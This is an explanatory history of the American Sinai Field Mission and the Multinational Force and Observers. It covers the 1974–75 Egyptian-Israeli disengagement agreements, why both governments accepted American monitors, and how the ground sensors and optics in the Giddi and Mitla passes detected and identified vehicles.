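# The Sinai Field Mission and the Multinational Force and Observers as Third-Party Monitors

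## What did Egypt and Israel need watched in the Sinai?

The Sinai Field Mission was an American civilian organisation that kept watch between the Egyptian and Israeli armies in the Sinai desert from 1976 to 1982. The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) succeeded it in April 1982 and still checks whether Egypt and Israel keep to the military limits in their 1979 peace treaty. Both are third-party monitors, which belong to neither side of an agreement and observe and report whether the sides keep it.

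The American mission was limited to 200 people, and its sensors covered about 620 square kilometres around two mountain passes. Some 4,000 United Nations soldiers were responsible for the rest of the line. Egypt and Israel, which had asked for the American mission, had fought four wars since 1948, and what they wanted watched was based mostly on their experience of the last two.

### Two roads through a ridge

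The Sinai is a triangle of desert, about 300 km wide along the Mediterranean coast and 370 km long from the coast to its southern tip. The Suez Canal forms its western edge, and Israel lies to the east. About 30 km east of the canal, an 800-metre ridge obstructs the way across, and two roads run through it, by the Giddi and Mitla passes. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, a State Department history of the American operation, the Giddi is about 25 km long and the Mitla about 30 km. In places the canyon is only 120 metres wide.

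Tanks can cross a good deal of open desert, but a mechanised division also needs a steady supply of fuel, ammunition and food. Most of the vehicles that carry these supplies have wheels and need roads or firm ground, as Vannoni (1998) explains in *Sensors in the Sinai*, a study for the American government's Sandia National Laboratories. The passes therefore matter more to a modern army than they did to an ancient one, and whoever holds them can cut off supplies to an enemy force on the far side of the ridge.

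Both recent wars showed the importance of the two passes. In June 1967 the Israeli army advanced west through them onto the plain beyond, which is ideal for tanks, and held the whole peninsula by the end of the war. On 6 October 1973 Egyptian engineers crossed the canal and broke through the Bar-Lev line, the Israeli fortifications on its east bank. Israel then brought its reinforcements and supplies through the passes. Vannoni notes that some military historians think the war would have gone differently if Egypt had immediately pushed on and captured them.

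The 1973 war taught Israel that it needed early warning of an attack. After six years of holding the Sinai, Israelis had believed their borders were safe, and then Egypt and Syria surprised them. "We need twelve hours of warning," Shimon Peres, the defence minister, said in March 1975, complaining that the withdrawal then under discussion would leave six. Egypt had lost the Sinai in 1967 and had made its recovery a national goal, but it also had reason to fear an Israeli attack. In under three weeks of fighting in 1973, both armies had crossed the Suez Canal in force, and the Israeli counter-attack had surrounded the Egyptian Third Army and left Cairo exposed.

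### The monitor that left in 1967

The Sinai had already had one monitor, and Israelis remembered its departure well. After Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the United Nations set up the first United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF I) to stand between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. UN Peacekeeping describes it as the organisation's first peacekeeping force. By May 1967 it had 3,400 men, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Egypt Presents Request to U.N. to Withdraw Its Troops from Egyptian Territory*. They were stationed in the Gaza Strip, along the Sinai border, and at Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the Strait of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south.

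The UN force's mission ended in three days. At ten in the evening on 16 May 1967, an Egyptian brigadier handed its commander, Major-General Indar Jit Rikhye, a letter from the Egyptian chief of staff. The chief of staff wrote that his troops had concentrated on the border and asked Rikhye to withdraw his men from the observation posts there, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode. On 18 May Egypt's foreign minister formally asked the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, to withdraw the entire force "as soon as possible". Thant cabled the orders that evening. He also told the General Assembly in a report that the withdrawal "may have grave implications for peace". The UN flag came down in Gaza on 19 May, according to the introduction to Thant's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1967). President Nasser then announced that he would close the Strait of Tiran to Israel again,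 and war began in early June.

How far the withdrawal caused the war is disputed. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* says the withdrawal triggered it. Thant rejected that charge in the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General*, blaming the crisis on the continuing Arab-Israeli conflict. In a United Nations report of 19 May, he also argued that Egypt had "a perfect right" to move its own troops up to the line, and that once it had done so, UNEF I no longer stood between the two sides and could not act as a buffer. As a peacekeeping force, it had no enforcement powers. Thant later denied that his decision had caused the blockade of the strait, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Thant Reports on His Withdrawal of U.N. Forces* (1967).

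Thant was probably right that a few thousand lightly armed men could not have stayed in front of an army whose government wanted them gone, but this did little to reassure Israel. Golda Meir, then its foreign minister, had asked publicly in 1957 what would happen to shipping in the strait if Egypt demanded that UNEF leave Sharm el-Sheikh. Ten years later Egypt made that demand and closed the strait to Israeli shipping. The demand gave Israel about three weeks' warning of the war, but it also left Israel without outside observers in the Sinai when it most wanted them, a point its negotiators raised again in 1975.

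### Sinai I: a thin strip by the canal

When the fighting stopped in October 1973, the two armies were entangled, with Egyptian troops east of the canal and Israeli troops west of it. A second UN force, UNEF II, moved in between them. It set up checkpoints on the road from Cairo to Suez and made sure the supplies going to the encircled Third Army contained nothing military. The cease-fire held poorly, and General el-Gamasy, the Egyptian chief of staff, later counted 452 incidents between it and the next agreement. Israel had to keep about 100,000 troops in the field to hold its ground west of the canal.

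The two chiefs of staff signed the next agreement, the Sinai I disengagement, on 18 January 1974. They met at a marker stone 101 km along the Cairo-Suez road, with the UN commander as witness, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 18 January 1974 from the Secretary-General* (1974) records. Israel drew back to a line that averaged about 20 km east of the canal. The text, which Indiana University Press has reprinted as *Egyptian-Israeli Agreement on Disengagement of Forces*, put UNEF II in a "zone of disengagement" between the armies, a strip 165 km long but only 6 to 10 km wide. Each side also had a limited-force zone next to this strip, where it could keep no more than 7,000 men, 30 tanks and 72 medium-range guns.

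During the withdrawal, Israeli troops handed each area they left to UNEF II, which held it for a few hours and then passed it to the Egyptians. The withdrawal was complete by 4 March 1974 and used no sensors. UNEF II then patrolled the strip and inspected the limited-force zones. American aircraft photographed them from high altitude, and each party continued its own reconnaissance on its own side.

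Sinai I left Israel in control of the passes and, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Demobilization Follows Disengagement Accord* reported at the time, of everything between them and the UN strip. Early warning at the passes therefore became a requirement only in the second agreement.

### Sinai II: the passes go to neither side

Egypt and Israel signed Sinai II, their second interim agreement, on 4 September 1975, after a year of bargaining in which the passes were the hardest question. Israel gave up the passes, which became part of a much larger buffer zone under UN control and closed to both armies.

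Article IV, in the text that appears as the U.S. State Department's *Egyptian-Israeli Disengagement Agreement*, defines the zones by lettered lines on a map. From west to east they run as follows:

- **Between lines F and E** lay the Egyptian limited-force zone.
- **Between lines E and J** lay the buffer zone, which contained both passes.
- **Between lines J and K** lay the Israeli limited-force zone, just east of the passes.

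The buffer zone ran for about 130 km, from the Mediterranean to the Gulf of Suez. It was about 56 km wide at the passes and narrowed to 16 km elsewhere. Sources differ on its distance from the canal. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* puts its western edge about 16 km away, while Vannoni gives the Egyptian zone between the canal and the buffer an average depth of 30 km. Further south, along the Gulf of Suez, Egypt regained a separate strip with the Abu Rudeis and Ras Sudr oil fields, where it could have civilians and police but no soldiers.

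Each side could keep eight infantry battalions in its limited-force zone, a total of 8,000 men, with 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces with a range of no more than 12 km. Neither side could place a weapon within range of the other's line. Anti-aircraft missiles had to stay at least 10 km behind the limited-force zones. Egypt had breached an earlier cease-fire in 1970 by moving its missiles up to the canal.

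The area around the passes that the Americans were to watch touched the Israeli line on the east but stopped about 8 km short of the Egyptian line on the west. An Israeli patrol that strayed over its line therefore reached the sensors immediately, while an Egyptian patrol first had to cross several kilometres of UN territory.

### Who watched what

No single monitor covered all of this. Sinai II shared the work between the UN, the United States and the two parties.

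| Monitor | What it watched | How |
|---|---|---|
| UNEF II | The buffer zone, both limited-force zones and the oil-field strip | Checkpoints, observation posts and patrols; inspections of the limited-force zones every two weeks, and within 24 hours if a party asked |
| Sinai Field Mission | The entrances to the two passes, and the parties' two surveillance stations | Ground sensors, three manned watch stations, and American officers at the stations' gates |
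| American reconnaissance aircraft | Everything between lines F and K | One flight every 7 to 10 days, or sooner on request |
| Egyptian and Israeli surveillance stations | The other side's territory, from high ground in the buffer zone | Visual and electronic equipment, with up to 250 staff at each station |
| Egyptian and Israeli aircraft | Up to the middle of the buffer zone | Seven flights a week for each side, at 15,000 feet or higher |

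UNEF II had about 4,200 men, with 124 UN truce observers alongside them. It was the only body on the list assigned to keep people out. The Americans at the passes reported what they saw, and UN soldiers stopped vehicles when necessary.

The American flights also helped the UN inspectors. Under Sinai I, the United States had let UNEF II see the aerial photographs only when a party complained of a violation. Under Sinai II, it gave the UN the same results that it gave Egypt and Israel, and Vannoni credits this additional information with a marked improvement in the inspections. At meetings with the two parties, the UN could now also point out where information was lacking and ask for more.

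Each of the two surveillance stations stood close to the other army's lines, inside a zone that its own army could not enter. Israel had built its station, J-1, on an escarpment near the western end of the Giddi Pass after the 1967 war and refused to give it up. An Israeli at J-1 could see ships moving on the canal. Egypt got a matching station, E-1, at the eastern end. These stations and the two sides' aircraft were what arms-control specialists call national technical means, the satellites, aircraft and listening posts that a state uses to check on another by itself. Neither side had to share what it learned from them.

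Reports of trouble went to a Joint Commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, chaired by a UN official. The commission could draw on all of these sources, including any intelligence that either party chose to share.

### What the words mean

Monitoring is the collection of facts, while verification is a government's judgement, from those facts, that the other side is complying. An American technician who logged an unknown lorry in the Mitla Pass was monitoring, and the ministers in Jerusalem or Cairo who decided whether it was a violation were verifying. Documents from the 1970s sometimes blur the two terms. The American proposal attached to Sinai II, for instance, uses "verify" for the civilians' work on access to the surveillance stations, where they counted people and vehicles and reported the result.

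The second distinction is between tactical and strategic early warning. Tactical warning is notice that forces are entering a particular place, such as the western mouth of the Giddi Pass. Strategic warning is notice of preparations deep in the other side's territory, such as divisions assembling beyond the canal. The sensors gave only tactical warning. Sinai II left each country to rely on its own station and aircraft for strategic warning.

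The Americans insisted on the distinction between tactical and strategic warning before they had installed any sensors. In December 1975 Israel asked them to move the western sensor fields about 5 km further west, to the junctions with the main north-south road. Israeli officials argued that this would give slightly earlier warning, which would matter if UNEF ever withdrew again. The American team refused because the two parties had already agreed the locations and because, in its view, the move would have turned a tactical system into a strategic one, which the agreement did not allow. Moving the sensors that far would hardly have helped Israel detect an army gathering west of the canal, so the objection looks more political than technical. Sensors in the passes could not provide Peres's twelve hours of warning, which had to come from J-1 and Israel's own aircraft.

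### Chronology

- **18 January 1974:** Egypt and Israel sign Sinai I.
- **4 September 1975:** They sign Sinai II.
- **22 February 1976:** The Sinai Field Mission officially begins sensor operations at the passes, on the day Israeli forces complete their withdrawal to the new line.
- **26 March 1979:** Egypt and Israel sign their peace treaty, which sets out a new system of zones.
- **July 1979:** UNEF II's mandate ends.
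- **25 January 1980:** Israeli forces leave the area of the passes, and the Americans shut down the sensors.
- **1 February 1980:** The Sinai Field Mission takes up inspection work, counting troops and weapons across about two-thirds of the peninsula.
- **April 1982:** Israel completes its withdrawal from the Sinai. The Sinai Field Mission closes and the MFO takes over, and it has monitored the treaty ever since.

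## Why did both governments accept American monitors in 1975?

Israel accepted American monitors mainly because they allowed it to leave the Giddi and Mitla passes without depending on a UN force that Egypt could expel again. Egypt accepted them because they helped get Israel out of the passes and tied the United States to the settlement. Both governments also received American money and promises in the same bargain, so it is hard to tell how much the monitors influenced either decision.

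### The March talks fail

In March 1975 Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, shuttled between Egypt and Israel seeking a second agreement. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wanted Israel out of both passes and out of its surveillance station at Um Hashiba, above the Giddi, which later became J-1. In return, Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, wanted a declaration of non-belligerency, meaning a formal end to the state of war. Sadat would only promise not to use force. According to *The Limits of Influence*, Rabin would not give up the passes for such a weak guarantee, though he was ready to let Egyptian troops advance to the western entrances and to return the Abu Rudeis oil field.

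As the talks collapsed, President Gerald Ford told Prime Minister Rabin of his "deep disappointment" with Israel's position (*President Ford Letter to Prime Minister Rabin Threatening Reassessment of Policy*, 1975). He then ordered a reassessment of American policy in the region. The reassessment led to a suspension of economic aid to Israel and a cut in arms supplies, according to the Center for Israel Education's *President Gerald Ford*. Israel therefore bargained that spring and summer under pressure from its main weapons supplier.

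Sadat moved first to break the deadlock. On 29 March he announced that he would reopen the Suez Canal and extend the UN force's stay by three months. Peres replied that Israel would make "significant concessions" if the canal reopened. The canal reopened on 5 June.

### Sadat's offer at Salzburg

Ford met Sadat in Salzburg, Austria, in early June. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Kissinger told Sadat that he needed a new idea to take to the Israelis, and suggested that Israel might keep its warning station for two years until it had built another. Sadat proposed instead that Americans man the stations. "Americans would be witnesses," he explained. "It would be a complete guarantee for the Israelis."

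Sadat made the offer twice in those 22 minutes, and the second time he called it "an important proposal". It would have removed Israeli personnel from the Giddi station, as he had demanded in March, while still giving Israel some warning of an attack. When Ford asked whether the Russians would agree, Sadat said they had no say.

Kissinger liked the idea and thought an American presence would be worth more to Israel than a three-year agreement. Ford thought he could sell it to the American public. Kissinger then proposed concealing its origin to avoid any impression of collusion between Egypt and the United States. When Rabin visited Washington the following week, Kissinger planned to tell him only that Sadat was willing to consider the question of the stations. He would present the specific proposal two weeks after the visit. Sadat even suggested that Ford could claim to have forced him to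 change his position.

According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for 12 June, Kissinger told Ford that he had seen Rabin alone and "floated the idea" of two warning stations with American staff. Rabin at first reacted very positively, then asked what it would cost. Kissinger concluded that Rabin saw the stations as a favour to Israel, and he advised Ford to preserve that impression and not to seem too eager.

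### Who proposed the warning system?

According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, Israel suggested an American early warning system at the passes, and Egypt agreed. Kissinger similarly said in September 1975 that the United States had agreed at the request of both parties, that the system was not an American initiative, and that "we were not particularly anxious to play this role".

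The declassified minutes show that this account is incomplete, though they do not contradict it outright. Sadat asked for Americans in the stations nearly three months before the agreement, and Kissinger then presented the idea to Rabin as his own. At Salzburg, Sadat referred to "the monitoring stations that we discussed", so the subject had come up before, and someone else may have been the first to mention Americans. Sadat is still the first person in these records to propose using them.

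Israel's contribution came later and took a different form. *Genesis* refers to the tactical system, the sensors and watch stations in the passes, while Sadat meant the strategic stations on the heights. According to *The U.S. Involvement in Sinai* (1985), a legal study, Kissinger told Congress that Israel had first hoped the United States would staff both strategic stations and hold them in "trusteeship". The Americans refused because the work would have taken about 1,000 people. They offered to supervise the stations instead, and later reluctantly agreed to run the tactical system as well. Sadat may well have been the first to propose Americans on the ground, and Israel the first to propose the tactical system they eventually ran.

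Israel's position also shifted over the summer, at least in public. In July Rabin said that Israel would prefer Israelis and Egyptians to man the warning system, according to the JTA's *Rabin Kissinger Talks End in Mood of Moderate Optimism*. The JTA's *Dinitz Says U.S. Israel See Eye to Eye on Latest Proposals* reported that Simcha Dinitz, the Israeli ambassador in Washington, acknowledged that summer that Israel's proposals included an American presence "in a surveillance role". The final agreement was consistent with both statements, since Israelis and Egyptians staffed their own stations and Americans watched the gates and the passes.

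Kissinger's reluctance deserves some scepticism too. In June he was keen on putting Americans in the stations, partly because the offer would protect the administration if the talks failed. Ford had the same thought in July, when the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records him telling Kissinger to make sure the Israelis knew that Americans would go into the warning station, "so if we have to go public". By September Kissinger was asking Congress, soon after the Vietnam War, to send Americans between two hostile armies, and saying he had never wanted the job helped his case. He may still have been sincerely reluctant about the tactical system, which required Americans to watch two mountain passes as well as two buildings.

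### Israel leaves the passes and keeps its station

In early June Israel was offering almost the reverse of what it finally accepted. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for 11 June, Kissinger reported that Rabin would give up the warning station but would not yet leave the passes. Ford asked whether the warning stations wouldn't address Israel's security concerns. Kissinger admitted that Rabin had a point, because Israel's military installations were just behind the passes.

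Rabin made the same argument to Ford later that morning. He said moving even one kilometre out of the passes would disrupt Israel's defences for two or three years. Egypt kept five divisions and two armoured divisions along the canal, and Israel would need time to build a new line. He also regarded the Sinai as his best source of leverage for a final peace, and he did not want to give up much of it in an interim agreement and then face demands for a full settlement six months later.

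Egypt and Israel disagreed about how far the passes extended. Egypt considered the Giddi to be 9 km long and the Mitla 21 km, while Israel considered them longer, according to minutes in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Kissinger briefly considered exploiting this disagreement. On 13 June he told Ford that he would have liked to draw the Israeli line at the eastern end without defining where the passes ended. Sadat could then say that the Israelis were out, and, as Kissinger put it, "Israel would know they weren't." The Ford White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) shows that he never proposed the idea. It would probably have caused a dispute at the first patrol. Closing the passes to both armies, with Americans watching the entrances, made this ambiguity unnecessary.

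By late August Israel had agreed to leave most of the area of the passes, but it now refused to give up the Giddi station. Kissinger returned to the region on 21 August. According to the record in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, he told the Israelis in one of the last sessions that a failure that night would be nobody's fault and would be "a Greek tragedy". Israel's draft of the *Annex to Egypt-Israel Agreement* (1975), also in the Ford Library, is dated 30 August, and Israel was still revising the text with the American delegation that evening. The parties initialled the agreement on 1 September.

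### What the U.S. Proposal promised

A separate document, the U.S. Proposal, set out the American role. Egypt and Israel accepted it as an "integral part" of their own agreement. Its main terms were these:

- **Reporting:** American civilians at three watch stations would "immediately report" any movement of armed forces into either pass, other than UN forces, and any preparations for such movement that they observed. The reports would go to both parties and to the UN force.
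- **Surveillance stations:** American civilians would check what Egypt and Israel did at their two stations, and everything that went in or out.
- **Size:** There would be no more than 200 Americans, all of them civilians, with only small arms for their own protection.
- **Duration:** The United States would stay for as long as the agreement lasted. It could withdraw its people only if it concluded that they were in danger or that their work was "no longer necessary".
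- **Dismissal:** If both parties asked the Americans to leave, the United States would treat their requests as "conclusive".

These terms did not require the Americans to stop anyone. The Proposal also did not let Egypt or Israel dismiss them on its own, a condition Israel had pushed hard for.

### A monitor that Egypt could not dismiss alone

The best-supported explanation is Israel's fear of another 1967. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records Rabin's meeting with Ford on 11 June, at which Rabin listed the international bodies that Israel had tried, including UNEF, and said, "The UN is no defense." He reminded Ford that the UN force of 1967 had an indefinite mandate. That mandate had not kept the force in the Sinai when Egypt wanted it gone.

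UNEF II had a weaker formal mandate than the American mission, which needed no vote in the Security Council. Sadat had extended the UN force only until July, and a Soviet veto could end it whatever Egypt wanted. When Kissinger raised the veto at Salzburg, Sadat replied that he could ask the countries with troops in the force to stay on at Egypt's request, though he could not say so in a letter. This would have avoided the veto but made the force depend even more on Egypt.

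In the August talks, an Israeli negotiator said his government wanted the Americans to stay until another agreement replaced this one, and wanted neither party to be able to veto their presence alone. He worried that "the wrong administration" in Washington might one day consult only the Egyptians and then leave, according to the minutes in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The final text gave Israel most of what it wanted.

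Israel's behaviour after the initialling also suggests that the monitors mattered to it. On 22 September Egypt signed the protocol that would put the agreement into effect, but Israel only initialled it. According to *The U.S. Involvement in Sinai*, Israel signed on 10 October, after Congress had approved the American role, and the agreement came into force only then. Israel would have had less reason to wait if it had seen the monitors as merely symbolic. But Congress's vote was also a test of broader American support, so the delay does not prove that Israel cared only about the monitors.

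The protection had gaps, because the United States was free to withdraw the Americans if they were in danger, and an Egyptian army massing near the passes might well have endangered them. Israel also did not expect the Americans to defend it. Rabin told Ford that international guarantees meant nothing to Israel and that it had never asked for a single American soldier. But the Proposal did give Israel a monitor that Egypt could not lawfully remove with a letter, the way it had removed UNEF I.

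None of this explains Egypt's consent, because Egypt had sent the UN force away. By accepting American monitors, Sadat was giving up some of his freedom to do the same again. He told Ford that he had no intention of starting a war, so he may have thought that he had little need of that freedom.

Some Americans who worked on the mission said both governments also accepted American monitors because they doubted the UN's competence. Owen Roberts, who became the Sinai Field Mission's deputy director in June 1976, recalled in ADST's *Sinai Reader*, a collection of diplomats' oral histories, that both parties had insisted the UN alone could not do the job well enough. He described UN outposts of five to ten men, mostly out of sight of one another and useless at night. Roberts was speaking in 1991 about a rival organisation, and he arrived after the negotiations were over. His description helps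 explain why the parties later valued the Americans, but it is weaker evidence of what they thought in 1975, when the documents show Israel worrying much more about whether the UN force would stay.

### Why Americans in particular

Neither Egypt nor Israel seems to have wanted a Swedish or Swiss mission, although one could also have operated outside the UN and stayed until both parties asked it to leave. Clayton McManaway, who set up the mission's headquarters in Washington, said in the same collection that both sides wanted a third party to notify them of movements "and they wanted Americans to do it".

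The Salzburg minutes make Sadat's reasons fairly clear. He was moving Egypt away from the Soviet Union and expected an interim agreement to be "a big blow to the USSR". He hoped to buy defensive weapons from the United States afterwards. He also told Ford that Egypt had "full confidence" in the Americans. This may have been partly flattery, but he had already accepted American reconnaissance flights that supplied photographs to both sides for over a year. Kissinger cited those flights at Salzburg as a precedent that would make the new role easier to explain at home.

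For Israel, the attraction was American involvement itself. Kissinger told Sadat that American staff at the stations would commit the United States "in a permanent way", and he thought this a better assurance for Israel than a promise about duration. An Egyptian army advancing through the passes would have had to go past American civilians and their watch stations, which would have given Israel a stronger claim on American help than an attack on Swedish peacekeepers. Rabin did not make that argument to Ford, and he warned that it would be a serious mistake to drag a major power into a local conflict. Israel plausibly wanted the monitors as a tripwire, but the evidence for this comes more from Kissinger's reasoning than from anything Rabin said.

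### The narrow mandate was mostly an American condition

The record only partly supports the idea that Egypt and Israel accepted the Americans because their role was so limited. Israel repeatedly asked for a larger American role. It wanted Americans to hold the strategic stations in trusteeship, but the United States refused. The limit of 200 people and the refusal to take on strategic warning made the mission acceptable to the American government and to Congress, which later attached its own conditions.

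The sensor-field dispute of December 1975 fits this pattern. The American survey team refused to move the western sensor fields closer to the Egyptian line, and its objection to strategic warning makes most sense as a way to protect the bargain. The move would have brought the sensors across much of the gap between the watched area and that line. Only these fields, which faced Egypt, would have moved, so Israel alone would have gained earlier warning.

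If the Americans had agreed, Egypt could have complained that they were working for Israel under a neutral title, and could have asked for a change of its own in the east. The American team held both governments to the map they had signed, so it did not have to judge which requests were reasonable.

The evidence that a narrow mandate mattered to Egypt is more indirect. Egypt was letting foreigners watch roads on its territory, and Sadat's foreign minister, Ismail Fahmi, was nervous about how other Arab governments would see the agreement. He warned at Salzburg that writing a long duration into a UN resolution "would raise hell with the Arabs". A few civilians who reported to both sides were easier to justify than a large American base. Roberts later thought that even this limited monitoring had been "barely acceptable to both parties".

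### Matching stations and independent intelligence

The value of Egypt's matching station, E-1, was partly political. Kissinger had told Ford on 13 June that Sadat would probably not accept Egypt at one end of the passes and Israel at the other "unless the positions are symmetrical". E-1 allowed Sadat to present the arrangement as equal. Without it, he would have had to explain why Israeli intelligence officers could remain on Egyptian soil, in a zone closed to the Egyptian army, while Egypt had nothing comparable.

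E-1 also gave Egypt a post overlooking the Israeli positions in the central Sinai, which it had lacked. The United States helped build the station, at a cost of about $13 million. E-1 is a poor test of any single explanation because it gave Egypt both equal treatment and independent intelligence, and was also a gift from the United States.

The evidence on how much independent intelligence mattered to Israel is mixed. Roberts thought that warning of an attack was too vital for any country to leave to a third party, and Israel's insistence on keeping J-1 in August seems to support this. Yet Rabin had been willing to give up the station in June, and the trusteeship Israel suggested would have put Americans in charge of it. The most likely explanation is that Israel wanted either the passes or the station. It could give up the station as long as its army held the passes, but once it had agreed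 to withdraw, it needed to see for itself what was happening on the canal, which sensors in the passes could not show.

This also helps explain why Israel could accept a tactical system run by someone else. If the Americans missed something or left, Israel would lose information about the passes, but it could still watch the Egyptian army from J-1 and its own aircraft. Israel would probably have been much more concerned about the 200-person limit if the monitors had been its only source of warning.

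### Aid, oil and secret promises

Both governments were also negotiating with the United States over aid. At Salzburg, Sadat told Ford that Egypt needed $1.5 billion, half of it from Arab countries. Kissinger said that the administration aimed to ask for $500 million for Egypt in the 1976 budget, and he described plans to raise more from Saudi Arabia, Iran, West Germany and Japan. He warned that if the United States had to hold back aid to Israel to get an agreement, Egypt's aid "would become hostage" to Israel's. Sadat proposed the American monitors during the same 22 minutes of conversation.

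Israel reportedly asked for $3.2 billion for the year, while the administration was willing to request less than two-thirds of that, according to the JTA's *Behind the Headlines March's Failure Is August's Success*. The article, written as Kissinger's last shuttle began, calls the plan for American civilians "cosmetic treatment" to make the withdrawal more palatable to Israelis. That judgement is hard to reconcile with Israel's later refusal to sign until Congress had approved the monitors, but it shows that some observers at the time thought the money mattered more than the monitors.

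The United States also gave Israel written assurances, which it tried to keep secret. Stein (2004) lists oil supplies, Israel's prospects of keeping the Golan Heights in a peace agreement with Syria, and a promise not to deal with the Palestine Liberation Organization until it recognised Israel's existence, rejected terrorism and accepted UN Security Council Resolution 242. In *Letter from U. S. President Ford to Israel's Prime Minister Rabin*, Ford added that the interim agreement would not require the United States to propose its own overall settlement.

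Some of these promises compensated Israel for something other than the passes. The oil pledge replaced what Israel would lose by returning the Sinai fields, which Rabin had told Ford supplied 60 per cent of its oil and saved it about $350 to $400 million. Ford's letter addressed Rabin's fear that the United States would make new demands after the withdrawal. On this reading, the monitors were there to make up for the loss of the passes. They could report an Egyptian column at the mouth of the Giddi, which a billion dollars' worth of extra tanks could not do.

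Other promises are much harder to separate from the monitors. In one of the secret agreements, the United States promised to consult Israel about the significance of any Egyptian violation and about "possible remedial action by the United States Government". Egypt received a similar assurance about Israeli violations. A report from the watch stations could therefore lead to American diplomatic pressure, although the monitors could only report. Both governments were accepting the US government's involvement along with its observers. Reports from a country with no aid to withhold and no weapons to sell would have mattered less.

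Israel was also under pressure. The United States had reduced its support in the spring, and by September Israel had good reason to want it restored. Neither government had to choose between the monitors and the aid, so the 1975 record cannot show whether either would have been enough alone. It does show that the monitors were necessary for Israel, which held up the agreement until Congress had approved them. For Egypt, it shows that Sadat was willing to propose them himself, in a conversation in which he also asked for money and weapons.

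## How did the sensor stations detect and identify a vehicle?

Ground sensors alerted technicians in three watch stations above the passes that something was moving, and the technicians then identified it by eye. On a typical day the sensors picked up about 200 vehicles and other objects, according to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, and almost all of them had permission to be there. Detecting a truck was therefore easier than telling whether it belonged in the pass, because an unauthorized truck could be the same make as an authorized one.

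### Following one truck

When a truck drove east along the Mitla road from the Egyptian side, its weight shook the ground, and a seismic sensor could detect the vibration from up to 500 metres away. The sensor's geophone, a small instrument on a spike, converted the ground movement into an electrical signal. The U.S. Army's manual for the sensor, *TM 5-6350-255-13*, instructed installers to push the spike upright into the ground and bury it under at least 15 cm of soil. A transmitter in the sensor's case sent a radio signal to the nearest watch station, where a chart recorder marked it on a strip of paper.

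A single mark showed only that something had moved. The operator learned more from the pattern of marks. Vannoni explains that the Americans had set the seismic sensors in strings of three at right angles to the road. A heavier vehicle set off sensors farther from the road, so the number that fired gave a rough idea of its weight. Each field had at least two strings. The order in which the strings fired showed the vehicle's direction, and the interval between them gave its speed. If two strings were a kilometre apart and the second fired 90 seconds after the first, the vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h. A camel walking at 5 km/h would have taken 12 minutes to cover the same distance.

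Operators recognised camels by the marks they made on the tape. In *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, a newspaper report of December 1976, Torgerson describes an American official showing him these marks and explaining that the spacing of the ticks gave the camels' speed. An operator could also estimate the number of vehicles in a convoy from the same tape.

The tape could not show who a truck belonged to, and many of the vehicles in the passes came from the same manufacturer, so the operator had to read their markings through binoculars or a telescope. UN checkpoints told the operations centre at the American base camp which vehicles were on their way to the two surveillance stations. If the operator still could not identify a suspicious truck, the Americans alerted the nearest UN unit, which sent a patrol to intercept it.

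Two technicians from E-Systems, the Texas electronics company that ran the system under contract, staffed each watch station at all times. Their shifts probably lasted 12 hours, the figure in both *Genesis* and Torgerson's report from the Giddi East station nine months after it opened. Vannoni, writing two decades later, gives 24 hours but may have mistaken round-the-clock staffing for the length of a shift.

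### Five kinds of sensor

Vannoni lists five kinds of ground sensor, with these ranges:

| Sensor | What set it off | Range for a vehicle | Range for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibration in the ground | 500 m | 50 m |
| Acoustic | Sound, once a seismic sensor had fired | 100 m | 30 m |
| Magnetic | Moving iron or steel | 15 to 20 m for a medium truck | 3 to 4 m, if carrying a rifle |
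| Strain cable | Pressure on a cable buried under a road or trail | Only when crossing the cable | Only when crossing the cable |
| Infrared | Something passing a point on a road or path | A gap 3 to 17 m wide | A gap 3 to 17 m wide |

Seismic sensors were the most common type. Dry, sandy soil carried vibrations so well that they could detect vehicles and people beyond their nominal ranges of 300 metres for a vehicle and 30 metres for a person. Installers had to keep them away from trees and bushes, which shook the soil when the wind blew.

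Most of the other sensor types depended on the seismic sensor. The acoustic unit was a microphone that used the seismic sensor's power and radio. It stayed off until the seismic sensor had fired three times within 20 seconds, then transmitted sound for 15 seconds, and the operator judged from the noise what was coming. The magnetic unit also plugged into the seismic sensor and could help distinguish a truck from a herd of camels, but only at close range. The strain cable, which could be several hundred metres long, produced a signal proportional to the weight crossing it.

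According to Vannoni, the Americans started with seismic sensors alone and added the other types later, as a backup and to detect more intruders. *Genesis* leaves out the magnetic type and suggests that the planners had chosen the strain cable before construction began. Both accounts can be true if the Americans chose the cable early but buried it after the seismic sensors.

Vannoni's account and the one in *Genesis* are harder to reconcile on the infrared sensor. Vannoni describes a transmitter and receiver on tripods, with two parallel beams running between them across a road. The order in which a vehicle broke the beams showed its direction. *Genesis* describes a passive device that sent out no beam and instead detected the difference in temperature between an intruder and the background in two separate fields of view.

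Passive detectors of this kind existed. Schwartz (1971) patented one (*Passive Intrusion Detector*) with two side-by-side elements that could indicate which way a warm target was moving, and suggested aiming it at a jungle path. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a later Army infrared sensor that was also passive and reported direction. The passive version is more likely, since *Genesis* came from the organisation that ran the sensors while they were in use. But Vannoni's description is specific enough that the mission may have used both kinds.

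### Seeing by day and by night

For daytime use, each station had a telescope and a pair of Zeiss binoculars that magnified 15 times. An operator could identify a large vehicle up to 20 km away in good conditions. The telescope impressed visitors, and Torgerson wrote that it let an operator count the notches on a fence post 18 miles (29 km) away. But *Genesis* reports that the telescope was awkward to focus, that its narrow view made moving objects hard to follow, and that heat haze blurred the image. The binoculars made up for most of these problems.

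At night the operators used an image intensifier, which amplified starlight and moonlight about 50,000 times. With it they could identify a vehicle at up to 5 km, a shorter range than in daylight, and make out a person at 1 km. The Sinai's many clear nights suited the device.

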